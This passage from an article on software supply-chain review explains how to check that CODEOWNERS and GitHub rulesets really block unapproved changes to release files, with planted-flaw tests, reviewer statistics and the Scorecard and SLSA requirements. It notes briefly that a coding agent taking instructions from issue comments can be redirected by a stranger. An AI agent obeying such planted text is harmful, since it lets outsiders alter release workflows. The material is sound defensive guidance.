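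- The total includes pull requests that changed no owned file. In repositories where the rules covered at most a tenth of the files, only 11% of pull requests touched an owned one.
- GitHub hides the membership of private teams. Two thirds of the pull requests that did touch owned files touched only files that belonged to teams, and the researchers had to record the owners as absent from all of these.
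- The researchers couldn't tell whether a project required an owner's approval, because GitHub doesn't publish the history of that setting. If a project only requests reviews, an owner who leaves a change to a colleague hasn't broken any rule.

A fairer measure comes from 120 repositories that each had at least ten pull requests touching files owned by a named individual. In the median repository, an owner approved 41% of those pull requests. Only 15 repositories reached 90%. If merges were blocked until an owner approved and nobody bypassed the block, the figure should be close to 100%, apart from changes the owners wrote themselves. Most of these projects therefore probably weren't enforcing owner approval, at least not for the whole period.

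Some listed owners may also be inactive. Lulla and colleagues manually checked ten owners who were not among their projects' 100 most frequent committers and found that three had made no commits and had neither opened nor reviewed a pull request from 2022 to 2024. A maintainer should compare the CODEOWNERS file with a list of recent reviewers.

### Testing the block with harmless pull requests

Maintainers can measure their project's control much better than an outside researcher can, because they know its settings and teams. The easiest test is to open a harmless pull request for each pattern in the CODEOWNERS file, such as one that adds a comment to `rollup.config.js` or a word to the description in `package.json`.

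Each pattern needs its own pull request. If one pull request changed every release file, a single working pattern would bring in the release team and hide the failure of the others. For each one, the maintainer can follow these steps:

1. Open the pull request from the agent's usual account and mark it as ready for review. GitHub should request the release team's review. If the agent's token can't change workflow files, GitHub should reject the push for those files, and a person can open that pull request instead.
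2. Wait for the automated tests to pass, then ask a developer outside the team to approve. GitHub should still block the merge.
3. Ask the required number of owners to approve. The block should disappear only after the last approval.
4. Push another harmless commit. GitHub should withdraw the approvals and block the merge again.
5. Close the pull request without merging it.

After each step, this command shows whose review GitHub is waiting for and whether it would allow the merge:

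```
gh pr view 57 --json reviewRequests,reviewDecision,mergeStateStatus
```

The tests have to pass first because a failed test can also block a merge. If a project uses both CODEOWNERS and the required reviewer rule, either could bring in the release team, so it may be unclear which one did. The maintainer can check CODEOWNERS separately by opening the file's page, where GitHub shows the owner and the CODEOWNERS line that assigns it.

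Two more pull requests complete the test. One should change only ordinary source code, to confirm that the release team isn't asked to review changes it doesn't need to see. The other should change `release.yml` on an old release branch, where the rules may be different.

The project should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the CODEOWNERS file, the ruleset or the release team, and whenever it starts using a new agent, which may happen often. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 44% of repositories that ran agents inside their workflows had removed all such workflows within a year.

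### Bypasses and approval times

Test pull requests show that the block works today. To find out whether people have been bypassing it, an administrator can look at the repository's rule settings. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard* describes charts, released in public preview, that show how often changes passed, failed or bypassed the rules over time. The charts also show which accounts bypass the rules most, with links to the individual cases.

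The administrator should be able to match each bypass of the release rules to a known emergency. If a release bot is at the top of the list of bypasses, the project has probably given it a standing exemption and should reconsider that exemption. A lack of bypasses is only partly reassuring, because an administrator could turn the ruleset off, merge a change and turn it on again. The organisation's audit log therefore needs checking as well.

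As a second check, the maintainer lists every merged pull request from the past few months that changed a release file and looks for an owner's approval of the final version. The result is the project's equivalent of the 41% in the public data. Every missing approval should have a recorded reason.

Approval times are harder to interpret because only very short ones are informative. If an owner approves 300 changed lines of workflow 40 seconds after GitHub requests the review, they can't have read the lines carefully, unless they had already seen the change elsewhere. If the approval takes two days, we can't tell how carefully the owner read the change, because they may have spent all but the last 40 seconds on other work. If a manager sets a target for approval times, owners will learn to wait before approving.

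Long waits are still worth tracking, because they tempt people to bypass the rules. If the median wait grows from a few hours to several days, the team needs another owner or a shorter list of files.

### Planting flaws to measure detection

None of these records shows whether owners notice dangerous changes. To measure that, a project can give owners changes with known flaws and count how many they find.

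The test should take place in a private copy of the repository that holds no secrets and can't publish anything, because an edited workflow can run before anyone has reviewed it. Someone outside the release team prepares the changes, for example 20 with a serious flaw and 20 harmless ones. Without the harmless ones, an owner could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The flaws should resemble real ones, such as an issue title inside a `run` line, a secret that more steps can now read, or a new step that alters the package before `npm publish`.

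The team has to agree to the test beforehand. They should know when it will happen, that some changes will contain flaws, and who will see the results, but not which changes are flawed. The results should cover the team as a whole rather than rank individuals, or people will have a reason to argue about each case instead of learning from it.

An owner should get credit only for identifying the planted flaw. As the tests of CodeRabbit showed, a reviewer can reject a dangerous change for an unrelated reason, and the author may then fix the wrong thing.

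Suppose the owners find 12 of the 20 flaws. Their measured detection rate is 60%, but a sample of 20 gives only an imprecise estimate. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true detection rates for such flaws that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 36% to 81%.

That range comes from an exact method. The Wilson method gives a slightly narrower range, 39% to 78%. Ogenrwot and colleagues used the Wilson method when checking their detection software. In one check, people confirmed 26 of 30 detections, or 86.7%, with an interval from 70.3% to 94.7%.

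| Flaws found | Measured rate | 95% interval (exact method) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

A team that finds all five flaws in a test could therefore still miss half of such flaws in the long run. Small changes between tests are also weak evidence that the team's detection rate has changed. If the team found 12 of 20 flaws this year and 15 of 20 next year, the difference could easily be luck.

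The intervals also assume that the reviews are independent. If two members of an eight-person team did all the reviews, we would learn little about the other six. A planted-flaw test probably overstates everyday performance, because people who know they are being tested are more alert than usual. In the experiment with the logged password, a security instruction alone raised detection sharply.

Forty reviews at 15 minutes each take ten hours, which is longer than a month of reviews takes in the earlier example. This may be reasonable once a year for a company with many releases. The date library's maintainers could try five flaws instead and treat them as training, since five are too few to measure anything.

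### One reviewer or two

If each owner finds 60% of dangerous changes, one owner will miss four out of ten on average. Two owners whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss the same change 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), or 1.6 out of ten on average. Because the 60% is uncertain, the true averages could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.4 for one owner and 0.4 to 4.1 for two.

The calculation for two owners is probably too optimistic, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each owner finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which is still 60% overall. Both owners will miss 1% of the easy flaws (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the hard ones (0.7 × 0.7), an average of 25%.

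| Reviewers | Average number missed out of ten |
|---|---|
| One owner | 4 |
| Two owners with unrelated mistakes | 1.6 |
| Two owners, half the flaws easy and half hard | 2.5 |
| Two owners who miss exactly the same flaws | 4 |

Real reviewers have further reasons to make the same mistakes. Members of one team often learned about workflows from the same colleagues. They see the same few lines around each edit and read the same confident description from the agent. The second owner may also read less carefully after seeing that the first has approved. According to the documentation for OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that grades projects' security practices, reviewers may also be colluding with the author or may even be the author using another account.

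A project can reduce the overlap by choosing owners with different knowledge, such as one who knows shell scripts and another who knows npm. The owners could even do better than 1.6 if each tends to find what the other misses. They can also write down their findings before reading each other's reviews.

To measure how often two owners miss the same flaws, both can separately review the same 20 planted flaws. If each misses eight and their mistakes are unrelated, they would both miss about three of the same flaws. If they both miss the same seven, the second review adds very little detection for its extra seven hours a month. It would still ensure that someone other than the person who gave the agent its task had approved the change.

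### What Scorecard and SLSA ask for

Two public standards let outsiders judge a project's review rules, and both put more weight on the number of reviewers than on code ownership.

Scorecard gives up to ten points for branch protection, in steps that a project must complete in order. Blocking forced pushes and branch deletion earns three points. Requiring one approval, along with some related settings, brings the total to six, and requiring an automated test brings it to eight. The ninth point requires both code-owner review and two approvals. For the tenth, the project must dismiss stale approvals and apply the rules to administrators. If a ruleset has anyone on its bypass list, Scorecard treats administrators as exempt.

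The configuration recommended for the date library requires only one approval for ordinary code, so it would probably get no more than eight points. Its code-owner rule would add nothing to the score. The score doesn't distinguish between a spelling correction and an edit to `release.yml`, so raising it isn't a good reason to require two approvals for every documentation fix.

A separate Scorecard check measures whether people reviewed roughly the last 30 commits. Reviews by AI don't count, because they don't ensure that a second person understands the code. But the check treats a change as reviewed if one person committed it and another merged it, even if the second person never read it. It deducts three points for unreviewed changes by bots and seven for a single unreviewed change by a person. An agent's unreviewed edit could therefore lower the score less if it came from a bot account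 than from a developer's, although the edit is equally dangerous.

A project's overall Scorecard score can hide missing code reviews. In September, OpenSSF Scorecard (2026) gave the foundation's own Allstar project 7.6 out of ten overall but zero for code review, because it found no approval on any of the five sets of changes it examined. Anyone who uses Scorecard to judge a release process should read the individual checks.

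OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners* recommends the setting but rates its absence as low severity. That rating is reasonable for a repository as a whole, where any competent colleague can review most changes, but it is too low for files that control publishing.

SLSA is a framework of security levels for the software supply chain, and its rules for source code deal more directly with agents. At Level 4, the highest, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch, including late additions. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a pull request from an agent's own account needs two human reviewers. The date library's rule of two approvals for release files matches this, but the project as a whole wouldn't reach Level 4 because its other files need only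 one approval.

SLSA lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, with Dependabot as its example. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent that takes instructions from issues would be hard to justify under this exception, because a stranger's comment can change what it does without changing its code.

From SLSA Level 3, a project also has to show that it has enforced its rules continuously. If an administrator turns off the release rule for an afternoon and someone merges a change, the project has to restart its record from a later commit. This requirement covers merges that a list of bypasses can miss. A small project that doesn't want a formal SLSA level can still log every change to its ruleset, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who made the change.
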